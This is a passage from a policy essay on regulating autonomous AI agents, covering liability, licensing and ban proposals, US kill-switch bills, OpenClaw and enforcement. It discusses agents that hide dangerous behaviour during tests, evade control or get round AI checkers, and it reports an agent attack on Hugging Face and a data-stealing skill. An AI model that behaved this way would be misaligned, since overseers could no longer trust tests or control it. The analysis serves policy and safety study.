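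Regulators have not always accepted ignorance as an excuse. When the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit claimants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument, because an organisation that deploys a system and uses its output is responsible for the results. Reed and colleagues accept that data protection law seems to make this responsibility almost absolute, but argue that in practice regulators tend to be lenient with a firm that followed their guidance and had sensible procedures, so the standard is closer to a duty of diligence.

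Their criticism is fair to a firm that bought an agent in good faith, but it overlooks the firm's decision to delegate. By their own account, autonomy does not alter responsibility when an AI only presents information and a person decides. The gap in responsibility appears when the owner removes that person. If courts and regulators excused harm because an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable, a firm would be responsible for more harm if it kept a human in charge than if it did not. The law would then increase the temptation to let the AI act, when it ought to offset it.

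Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but extend regulation to suppliers. The FCA already requires financial firms that outsource important work to make their suppliers promise, among other things, to disclose problems and admit auditors. The UK Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Reed and colleagues expect the few companies that supply the main AI models to become candidates. But many suppliers are foreign, and their governments may object.

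Reed and colleagues would also have regulators monitor agents while they work, with live access to logs and possibly the power to suspend the agents. They expect other AI systems to do most of this monitoring, because people could not do it fast enough. Regulators would then be using the arrangement Anthropic adopted for its programming agent, in which one AI checks another. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may learn to get round the checker, a weakness that Anthropic's arrangement shares.

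Reed and colleagues suggest, as an interim standard, that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Judges could apply this with the help of human experts. However, a standard for single decisions is too lenient for a system that makes far more of them than a human does. A clerk who handles 20 refunds a day and gets 1 per cent wrong makes one mistake a week. An agent with the same error rate that handles 20,000 a day makes 200 mistakes a day, perhaps all of the same kind. Reed and colleagues also worry that agents built on similar models could make the same move at once and destabilise a market. Their standard would need to be combined with limits on totals, which trading rules already include.

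### Whether liability could remove the owner's gain

Liability could in principle counter the temptation to let an AI act, without any rule about autonomy. If owners had to pay for all the harm their agents cause, they would let a system act only where the benefit exceeded the harm. People disagree about whether courts can make owners pay enough.

Take the earlier example of an agent that saves its owner $5 on each task but destroys records worth an average of $10 per task, and suppose the records belong to other people. Suppose also that precautions costing $1 per task would halve the harm to $5. Even with precautions, then, letting the agent act costs society $6 to save $5, and a person should stay in charge. Whether the owner sees it that way depends on the liability rule:

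| Liability rule | Owner's best choice if the agent acts | Owner's gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| Owner never pays | No precautions | $5 |
| Owner pays only if careless | Precautions | $4 |
| Owner always liable, but victims recover 60% of their losses | Precautions | $1 |
| Owner always liable, and victims recover everything | Precautions | −$1 |

Only the last rule can remove the owner's gain. With precautions in place, the owner keeps $4 and pays $5*r*, where *r* is the share of losses that victims recover. The owner therefore stops delegating only when *r* is above 80 per cent. Recovering that much would be hard for victims who may not know which agent harmed them or which company in the supply chain to sue.

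Under negligence, the ordinary rule of liability for carelessness, the owner takes precautions but the victims bear the remaining $5 of harm. Liability also depends on what the owner could have foreseen. Hawthorne (2026), in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, notes that leaders of prominent AI companies have warned that even the best safeguards may not stop agents from doing things their users did not authorise. After such a warning, a developer can hardly claim that unauthorised actions in general were unforeseeable, though it might still claim that a particular one was. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, above all for model developers. Firms consulted by the DRCF wanted responsibility divided into tiers along the supply chain. This might make whoever could have prevented the harm pay for it, but it could also let each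 company blame another.

Even a perfect liability rule can't fully compensate victims when the damages exceed what the company can pay. DeSantis made this point in October, after Axios reported that large banks had found unapproved agents operating in customers' accounts. He wrote that one victim could perhaps recover the money from the AI company, but if agents emptied millions of accounts, the company would go bankrupt and the victims would not get all their money back. He thought criminal liability for executives would be "necessary but completely insufficient". The Axios report did not show that agents had started draining accounts.

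Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs agents that each year have a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million a year. If letting the agents act earns it $100 million a year, it will do so even though it is legally liable for all the harm. Compulsory insurance would help if an insurer charged a premium close to the expected harm, but few insurers could cover a $500 billion loss either.

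Liability is therefore most likely to remove the temptation where accidents are frequent, traceable and small enough for the owner to pay for, such as wrong orders and lost refunds. It does least about the rare disasters that people proposed oracles to prevent. Before the courts had settled who would pay, Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi imposed their own restrictions.

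## Proposals to license or prohibit highly autonomous AI

The threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to stop a company from building agents if it could never pay for the worst accident they might cause. Some researchers therefore want governments to decide in advance which systems anyone may build.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes prohibiting very capable agents that plan far ahead. Michael Cohen's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who proposed Scientist AI a year later, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes licensing AI systems according to their properties and limiting compute, the amount of calculation used to train and run them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) opposes developing agents that can write and run their own code without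 limits.

| | Cohen and colleagues | Aguirre | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Very capable agents that plan over long horizons | Systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent | Agents that create and run new code |
| Test | The resources needed to build one | The three properties, plus total compute | What the AI model controls in a program |
| Duty | Do not build it | Obtain a licence and accept strict liability; stay below the compute caps | Do not develop it |
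| Enforcer | Governments, by controlling those resources | National regulators and courts, later an international agency | None named |

### Why passing a test may mean little

Cohen and colleagues argue that agents that plan far ahead have an incentive to deceive people and evade their control. People who can correct an agent or switch it off can also stop it from reaching its goal, and a good enough planner would take this into account.

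A long horizon matters because an agent that has one loses little by behaving well during a test. Suppose a company tells an agent to maximise its profits over ten years, and tests it for a month before release. An agent willing to falsify the accounts could stay honest for that month and still have 119 months left in which to falsify them. An agent that planned only a day ahead would have no reason to wait.

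Suppose one agent in five is dangerous. If safe agents always pass the test and dangerous ones fail it half the time, an agent that passes has a one in nine chance of being dangerous. If dangerous agents recognise the test and always pass it, passing leaves the chance at one in five.

Testers could instead give the agent a real opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does. That test would be dangerous with a very capable agent. OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

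Tests still catch some dangerous behaviour, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Cohen and colleagues can answer that their claim is about more capable agents, which would be better at hiding such behaviour. That is reasonable, but it means nobody could tell when testing had stopped working, because fewer failed tests could mean either that agents had become safer or that they had become better at hiding dangerous behaviour.

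For this reason, Cohen and colleagues would forbid developers to build a sufficiently capable agent, rather than wait to examine a finished one. They also propose mandatory reporting and stringent controls on the resources needed to build such an agent. A regulator would have to estimate those resources, such as the amount of compute, before anyone had built the agent, so the estimate could be far too high or far too low.

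The controls would also have to cover systems that are not yet agents. Barak estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation for an early chatbot went into its passive stage. If the same were true of a dangerous agent that took 10²⁷ FLOP in total, turning the passive model into an agent would take only 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the amount that triggers the EU's strictest duties. A regulator who looked only at that last step would probably miss the agent.

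### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, thinks the risk is greatest when a system combines autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent, while AlphaGo is very capable but only at Go.

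His licensing scheme has five tiers:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and controls such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
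| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Tier 3 is a demanding licence rather than a ban. Aguirre says that a guarantee should consist of a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. Nobody knows how to produce one for a general-purpose AI agent, so for now tier 3 would probably amount to a ban.

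Under Aguirre's definition, a system is strongly autonomous if it can perform complex tasks of many steps without much human oversight, or if it "can easily be made to". The owner of a highly intelligent general oracle therefore could not avoid tier 3 just by pointing out that it only answers questions. The regulator would also ask how much work it would take to make the oracle act, and the greenhouse owner needed only one short program.

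This closes a loophole but creates a difficulty for the rest of Aguirre's plan. He says people could still have "smart and general passive 'oracles'", but concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If he is right, few powerful oracles would qualify as passive, and the rules would restrict the rest almost as tightly as agents. He suggests training models with a limited ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make an oracle harder to turn into an agent, but would also take away some of the answers that owners most want.

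Liability would give owners another reason to keep a system passive. Aguirre would make developers and operators of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim full damages from any responsible company, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and a judge could halt work that endangered the public. A company could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that it used at most a tenth of the compute allowed by the caps.

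Joint liability would help the bank customer who cannot tell which company in the supply chain caused a loss. Personal liability would give executives a reason to be careful even when the company would go bankrupt. But Aguirre doesn't expect liability to prevent large-scale disasters, so he also proposes regulation and the caps.

### How high the caps are

Aguirre proposes initial caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the rate at which a system runs. Developers would have to report their compute once it reached a hundredth of either cap.

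According to Aguirre, the first cap exceeded the compute used to train any AI system by March 2025. It was 100 times the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk and ten times the level at which a since-rescinded 2023 US executive order required developers to register. Even so, a developer already using a fifth of the allowed compute and quadrupling its use every year would reach the cap in about 14 months.

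The second cap, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, corresponds to roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, at a total price of about $500 million. This is scaled up from Aguirre's figures, which equate 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100s, or 100 of the newer B200s, priced at about $5 million. A cluster running continuously at the cap would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days.

A low enough speed limit would also weaken the owner's temptation to let the AI act, because removing the human reviewer saves a smaller share of the time when the AI is slow. Aguirre's limit is far too high for that. If an analysis took 10¹⁷ operations, a system running at the cap could finish it in a thousandth of a second, and a one-minute review would still account for almost all of the delay. The limit is intended to prevent runaway superintelligence and would hardly affect ordinary agents.

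His accounting rules address the problem that Barak's ratio creates for a regulator. The compute of an adapted model includes everything that went into the original, plus the adaptation. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the large model's training compute counts too. An owner who turns a passive model of 10²⁷ FLOP into an agent therefore cannot declare only the 10²⁴ FLOP used for the adaptation.

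Aguirre would enforce the caps mainly through the few companies that make advanced AI chips. Large clusters would report how much they had computed to a remote "governor" and would need its regular permission to keep running. He suggests the US government begin by asking companies to halt any training run above the cap, then introduce licensing within about a year. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would later agree on common limits and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

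### Drawing the line at new code

Margaret Mitchell and her three co-authors worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents would attack the following year. They rank AI systems by how much of a program the model controls:

| Level | What the model does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces an output that does not affect the program's course | Everything |
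| Router | Chooses between paths through the program | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a function and the inputs for it | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Chooses each step and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Creates and runs new code | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should stop at the fourth level of autonomy. They compared the benefits and risks of autonomy for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits, such as efficiency and help for users, grew with autonomy, but so did many risks. Their best argument for this limit is about security. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such restrictions in ways the developers did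 not foresee.

A rule that covers only AI that writes its own code would not apply until long after an oracle had become an agent. The owner could give the oracle tools, let it choose its own steps and leave it to work all night without breaking the rule. Knight Capital's router caused huge losses while running only functions that people had written. A multi-step agent with access to a bank account could also do great damage without writing any code.

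The line might also catch fairly safe systems. ChatGPT's sealed-off code interpreter wrote and ran programs, which puts it at the top level of the table. But elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would make the interpreter acceptable. This second definition works only if the constraints hold, and OpenAI's failed in September 2026.

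Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit. Programmers would disagree, since agents such as Claude Code are valuable largely because they write code, run it and correct their mistakes. The conclusion is more convincing for decisions where one error could be catastrophic. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

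### Whether compute is the right thing to measure

A compute cap would stop a passive model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP but allow an agent trained with 10²⁵, even if the agent could empty bank accounts. Aguirre admits that compute is a rough proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He argues that compute is easy to count and that the cap is only a backstop, while the three-property test deals with autonomy. Regulators would still have to use judgement to assess autonomy, because the amount of compute used to train a system indicates little about it.

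*Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, would base the rules on the sequences of actions that an agent takes autonomously. That measure is closer to what an owner gives up when they stop requiring human approval. It would also cover the programming agents whose users let them take ten actions for each instruction. But a regulator can observe these sequences only once the agent is running, which is too late if Cohen and colleagues are right about testing.

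A fixed cap on compute would become less strict as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites evidence that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, work that took 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 would take about 10²⁵ in 2030. The regulator would have to lower the cap by 60 per cent every year to keep it equally strict, and each reduction would affect more companies.

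### The benefits people would give up

Restricting agents would also mean losing useful ones. Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little", because narrow systems and well-supervised tools could provide most of what they want from AI. AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4. He accepts that the delay to some cures would be a real loss, but argues that society can still build an advanced agent later, whereas it may not be able to undo a disaster.

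That argument is strong when the feared disaster is permanent. It is weaker for someone who will die before the delayed cure arrives, and when applied to agents whose mistakes people can reverse, such as those that edit software. Mitchell and colleagues would allow semi-autonomous agents, which would keep most of the benefits but also many of the risks.

Companies might lose less from such a law than they fear. In the earlier two-company game, both earn more if they both hold back than if they both let their AIs act, and if the law binds both, neither has to worry that holding back will lose it customers to the other. Customers could still be worse off if the agents would have saved them more than the companies spent on competing.

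### The planning overhang

Restricting agents while oracles continue to improve could make a later shift from oracles to agents more abrupt. Oracles would get better at planning and forecasting, and whoever eventually built an agent could connect it to the best planner available. Some critics call this accumulated ability a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computers improve before anyone has the software to exploit them.

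If planners become twice as capable every year and a ban on agents lasts four years, the first agent people meet after the ban will have 16 times the planning ability of one built when the ban began. Without the ban, they would have met agents with planning abilities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years and could have learned from the accidents at each stage. A planner that has just reached human level also adds little to what people can already do, but it could transform an agent that was otherwise bad at planning.

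Some people conclude that developers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners. Anthropic reasoned somewhat similarly when it introduced computer use early, while the stakes were low. But hurrying makes sense only if agents will arrive whatever governments do and their early accidents are small enough to learn from. People could also use the years of a ban to prepare, with passive planners helping them find weaknesses in computer networks or check the actions of future agents.

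The size of the overhang depends on which rule is adopted. Aguirre's caps apply to planners as well as agents, so they limit how much ability can accumulate. The rule that Mitchell and colleagues propose does not limit how well a passive system can plan. Cohen and colleagues' proposal would limit planners only if its controls on resources applied before a system became an agent.

### Bills that would let the government stop a model

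The US government has already intervened without a law of this kind. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. By early December, Congress had before it several proposals that would create or define such a power:

| Proposal | When the power applies | Who could stop the system |
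|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a company reports a serious incident | Department of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act | A developer's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | A model poses an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| MONITOR Act | Before any release of an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |

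Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the first of these, which Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced on 23 July. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their systems. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the earnings requirement would exempt a new model in its first year, however dangerous it was.

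Another gap in the bill is that it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents began the attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, during a test, using a model the company had not released. Cohen and colleagues warn about this stage, when a developer has built an agent and is trying to find out whether it is safe.

Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent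 evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

These steps could work against a planned release, but they are slow for an agent that has already escaped. Knight Capital's losses, for comparison, built up in 45 minutes. The draft's damage threshold of $1 billion is also high. Agents that stole $50,000 from each of 10,000 bank customers would do only half that much harm.

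Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would stop any other federal agency from halting a model on its own authority. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this after its experience in June, but a judge's approval would also protect companies from a government that used safety as an excuse to punish them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

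The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make developers of the most capable models publish plans for managing severe risks and submit to independent review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development, backed by civil or criminal penalties (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). This power would cover systems a company has not yet released, which the Kill Switch Act does not.

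In September, Senate negotiators were also discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged two newer texts the most comprehensive so far. One is a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The other is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and is therefore the closest of the bills to Aguirre's licensing scheme.

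None of the reported provisions would require a person to approve an agent's actions. The bills base their rules on the harm a model could do, so an owner could still turn a permitted oracle into an agent unless the regulator treated the change as a new danger. The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September, covers agents specifically, but it would only have a federal standards body write guidelines for tracking and controlling them.

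Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a broader bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. WLRN quotes their definition, which includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". The definition makes no exception for systems that only answer questions, so the bill could prohibit a superhuman oracle as well as a superhuman agent. Prohibiting both would prevent a planning overhang above the human level, but would also rule out the research assistant that Bengio hopes to build.

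Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, when any bill that has not passed will lapse. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will struggle to regulate AI, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

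## Free agent software and open models: the obstacles to enforcement

Neither the laws in force nor the main bills in Congress would stop an owner from letting an oracle act. A country could go further and allow AI systems to answer questions but not to act. An inspector visiting a small firm that uses an AI model to chase unpaid invoices would then have to find out whether the firm was obeying the rule.

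### The loop that turns answers into actions

A short algorithm is enough to turn a model that only writes text into an agent:

1. Give the model a goal and a list of the commands it may use.
2. Ask it for the next command.
3. Carry out the command.
4. Add the result to the text that the model will read next.
5. Return to step 2, unless the model replies that it has reached the goal.

At the invoice firm, the goal is to get 300 late customers to pay. The model first answers with a command to list every invoice more than 30 days overdue, and the program around the model runs the search and returns the list. The model then answers with a reminder addressed to the first customer, and the program sends it. As in the greenhouse, the model only answers, and only step 3 affects anything outside it. A programmer can write a basic version of the loop in a few dozen lines.

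Auto-GPT, a free program released in March 2023, made the idea popular by running OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop of this kind. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced plugins for ChatGPT with limits on what they could do, but an outsider who paid for access to the model could write step 3 without those limits. Auto-GPT often went round in circles and finished nothing. This was due more to the model than to the loop, and better models soon arrived.

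### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. A user installs it on a computer and sends it requests through a messaging app such as Signal or Telegram. OpenClaw passes each request to a model the user has chosen, for example Claude or DeepSeek, and carries out the commands the model returns. It can use the user's e-mail, calendar and other accounts. Folders of instructions, called skills, explain how to do particular jobs, and outsiders can write and share them. The licence allows anyone to copy and change the program for free.

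OpenClaw spread very quickly. Willison (2026) noted that in less than three months it had attracted 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars, and people had made 47,700 copies of the code to develop for themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls OpenClaw and its derivatives the fastest-growing open source projects in history. However, people can star a project without using it, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people run the program every day. Some of the excitement was hype. One company promoted an easy version during the Super Bowl, but Willison found that customers could only reserve a name at that point.

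The people who did run OpenClaw accepted obvious risks. One of its own maintainers warned that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who did not understand a command line. Security researchers at Cisco tested a skill written by an outsider and found that it secretly sent the user's data elsewhere. Jack Luo, a computer science student, discovered that his agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches, although he had not explicitly told it to. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus in February 2026, yet by May Microsoft was internally testing a product based on it. Microsoft's decision is better evidence of the owner's temptation than OpenClaw's GitHub stars, because the company knew the danger and had plenty of other software to use.

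A regulator would struggle to find anyone who could change every copy of OpenClaw. Its developer, Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's promise that the program would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's support. The inspector's government could order the foundation to remove step 3 from the next version, but thousands of people already have the code and could keep the old version.

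### China's restrictions

China responded within months. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, so that it could be checked and possibly removed. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) adds that for some employees the ban extended to personal phones. Publicly, a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published security guidelines, and the central bank warned about AI in finance,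 according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

These restrictions resemble an employer's rules more than a law against autonomous agents. The authorities worried about leaks and deleted data, and they acted where they already controlled the computers. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were competing to sell OpenClaw products. Tencent's share price rose nearly 7 per cent on the day it announced three of them, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster*, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu launched versions that run on Chinese models. National policy calls for AI to reach 70 per cent of key industries by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Even a government with unusually strong control over its internet chose to keep the agent out of sensitive offices while encouraging the industry around it.

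### When a person only pastes the answers

The inspector finds no loop at the invoice firm because a clerk performs steps 3 and 4 by hand. The clerk copies each of the model's commands into a terminal (a window for typing instructions to a computer) and pastes the result back into the chat. Whether the firm has broken the rule depends on what the rule was meant to protect.

| What the clerk does | Who carries out the command? | Who decides? |
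|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer, checks the account and writes a reminder | Clerk | Clerk |
| Reads each command, then pastes it | Clerk | Clerk, if the reading is careful |
| Pastes each command without reading it | Clerk | Model |
| Clicks "approve" before the program runs each command | Program | Depends on whether the clerk reads it |
| Sets the goal in the morning and leaves | Program | Model, apart from the goal |

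A law that requires a person to carry out each command is fairly easy to inspect, but a clerk who pastes commands without reading them would comply, while one who carefully approves each command before the software runs it would not. A law that requires a person to decide on each command protects the right thing, but the inspector then needs evidence that the clerk was paying attention. The firm's records might supply some. A clerk who pasted 400 commands in an hour, for example, had an average of nine seconds for each. A legal minimum of, say, 30 seconds would not help much, because the clerk could wait without reading. The inspector could get better evidence by slipping a harmful command in among the ordinary ones, as Anthropic did in its experiment with programmers, though this would require the cooperation of the software's supplier.

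Autonomous weapons present the same problem. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a weapon counts as autonomous if, once a person has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. With a remotely operated drone, the operator may make those choices. Public information does not always show how far a person was involved in a particular attack. If outsiders cannot establish this for a missile strike, they will find it even harder to establish how far a person was involved in sending an e-mail about an invoice.

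A strict definition of acting would also cover harmless software. A spam filter that uses a language model reads each message and moves some of them to another folder, without anyone approving each move. Lawmakers could exempt low-risk actions, but someone would have to draw up a list of them, and the inspector would have to check every command against it.

### Private code and models that nobody can recall

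An inspector would struggle to find the software loop that a firm uses to let a model act. The loop is a small file among thousands on an office computer, it looks like any other automation, and an employee can delete it while the inspector waits at reception. Searching every office computer in the country would be expensive, and many people would think it worse than the problem.

If the firm rents its model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the developer has its own records of how the model is used. Results sent back a fraction of a second after each answer, all night, would suggest that a program is using the model rather than a person. But if the firm has downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, the developer has no such records, because the firm can run both the model and the program on its own machines.

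Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability that researchers measure. Suppose the best closed model first becomes dangerous as an agent in January 2027, and its developer follows the rules and keeps it as an oracle. On their estimate, a model of similar ability could become available to download between April 2027 and January 2028. The EU postponed its high-risk rules by 16 months, which by itself is longer than the 12-month upper estimate.

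A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, and users can remove the safeguards cheaply. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), a guest commentary, reports that people stripped the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees. A company that keeps its model closed might still lose it to theft or a leak. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected that people could copy AGI cheaply and spread it quickly, even if the first one was very expensive to develop.

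Developers can make an open model safer before they release it. Casper and Mindermann say that careful filtering of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard for users to undo, and they want developers to test a model by deliberately retraining it for harm. These measures might keep instructions for a biological weapon out of a model. They offer little help with the rule against acting, because developers cannot filter out a model's ability to direct a program without also losing its ability to advise a person on what to do next.

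The size of the strongest open models helps the inspector a little. These models are too large for an ordinary laptop, so many users rent computers to run them, and the company that owns those computers can see who its customers are. This advantage shrinks as smaller models improve.

### When a fine deters

A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes a breach, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the firm gains by breaking the rule. The EU's ceiling for developers of general-purpose models, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, applies to other duties, but it is a reasonable guess at what a government might threaten here. The table shows the smallest gain that would tempt a firm to break the rule.

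| Chance of detection | Autonomy pays if worth more than | For a firm with a turnover of €60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% of turnover | €90 million |
| 20% | 0.6% of turnover | €360 million |
| 50% | 1.5% of turnover | €900 million |
| 100% | 3% of turnover | €1.8 billion |

A gain of 0.6 per cent of turnover is small. For a company that spends 5 per cent of its turnover on customer service, an agent that cut that spending by an eighth would be worth slightly more. If autonomy is worth more than 3 per cent of turnover, the maximum fine is too small to deter the company, however frequent the inspections.

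A government could also confiscate the gain when it catches a firm. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, this raises the threshold only from 0.6 to 0.75 per cent of turnover, because the firm still keeps its profit four times out of five. An order to withdraw a product would deter firms more. If it cost a company 10 per cent of its turnover on top of the 3 per cent fine, the expected loss would be 20 per cent of 13 per cent, or 2.6 per cent of turnover.

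Most firms do not decide whether to obey a law just by calculating whether breaking it would be profitable. Many obey because it is the law, or because their customers would be angry to learn that they had broken it. But the firms with the most to gain from breaking this rule are also the most likely to make that calculation.

Individual users are hard to deter because they are unlikely to be caught. Suppose a country has 250,000 private installations of a program like OpenClaw, and 100 inspectors who each check 250 of them a year, or a tenth of the total between them. If half the users manage to hide the program, the chance of detection falls to 5 per cent. To deter a freelancer who gains $5,000 a year from an agent, the fine would then have to exceed $100,000. Few courts would impose that on someone whose agent had sent reminders about invoices.

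Developers are far fewer, and an inspector can visit each of them many times a year, but they do not control everything an agent does. Casper and Mindermann say that developers, the firms that deploy agents, cloud companies and open source communities share responsibility for managing agents' risks, and that none of them can make agents reliable and secure alone.

### Rival states and the US-China dialogue

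Even if a country solved all these problems, its firms could rent an agent hosted abroad, and its researchers could move. Given Sotala and Yampolskiy's warning about a single uncooperative country, a rule against letting AI act would need at least the consent of the United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest models.

Governments are also owners, and a legislature may push them to remove people as well as restrain them from doing so. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that in 2000 the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, although an unmanned aircraft can still have a remote pilot.

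In late September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The next round of talks is due in November. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks a likely reason to use the channel would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

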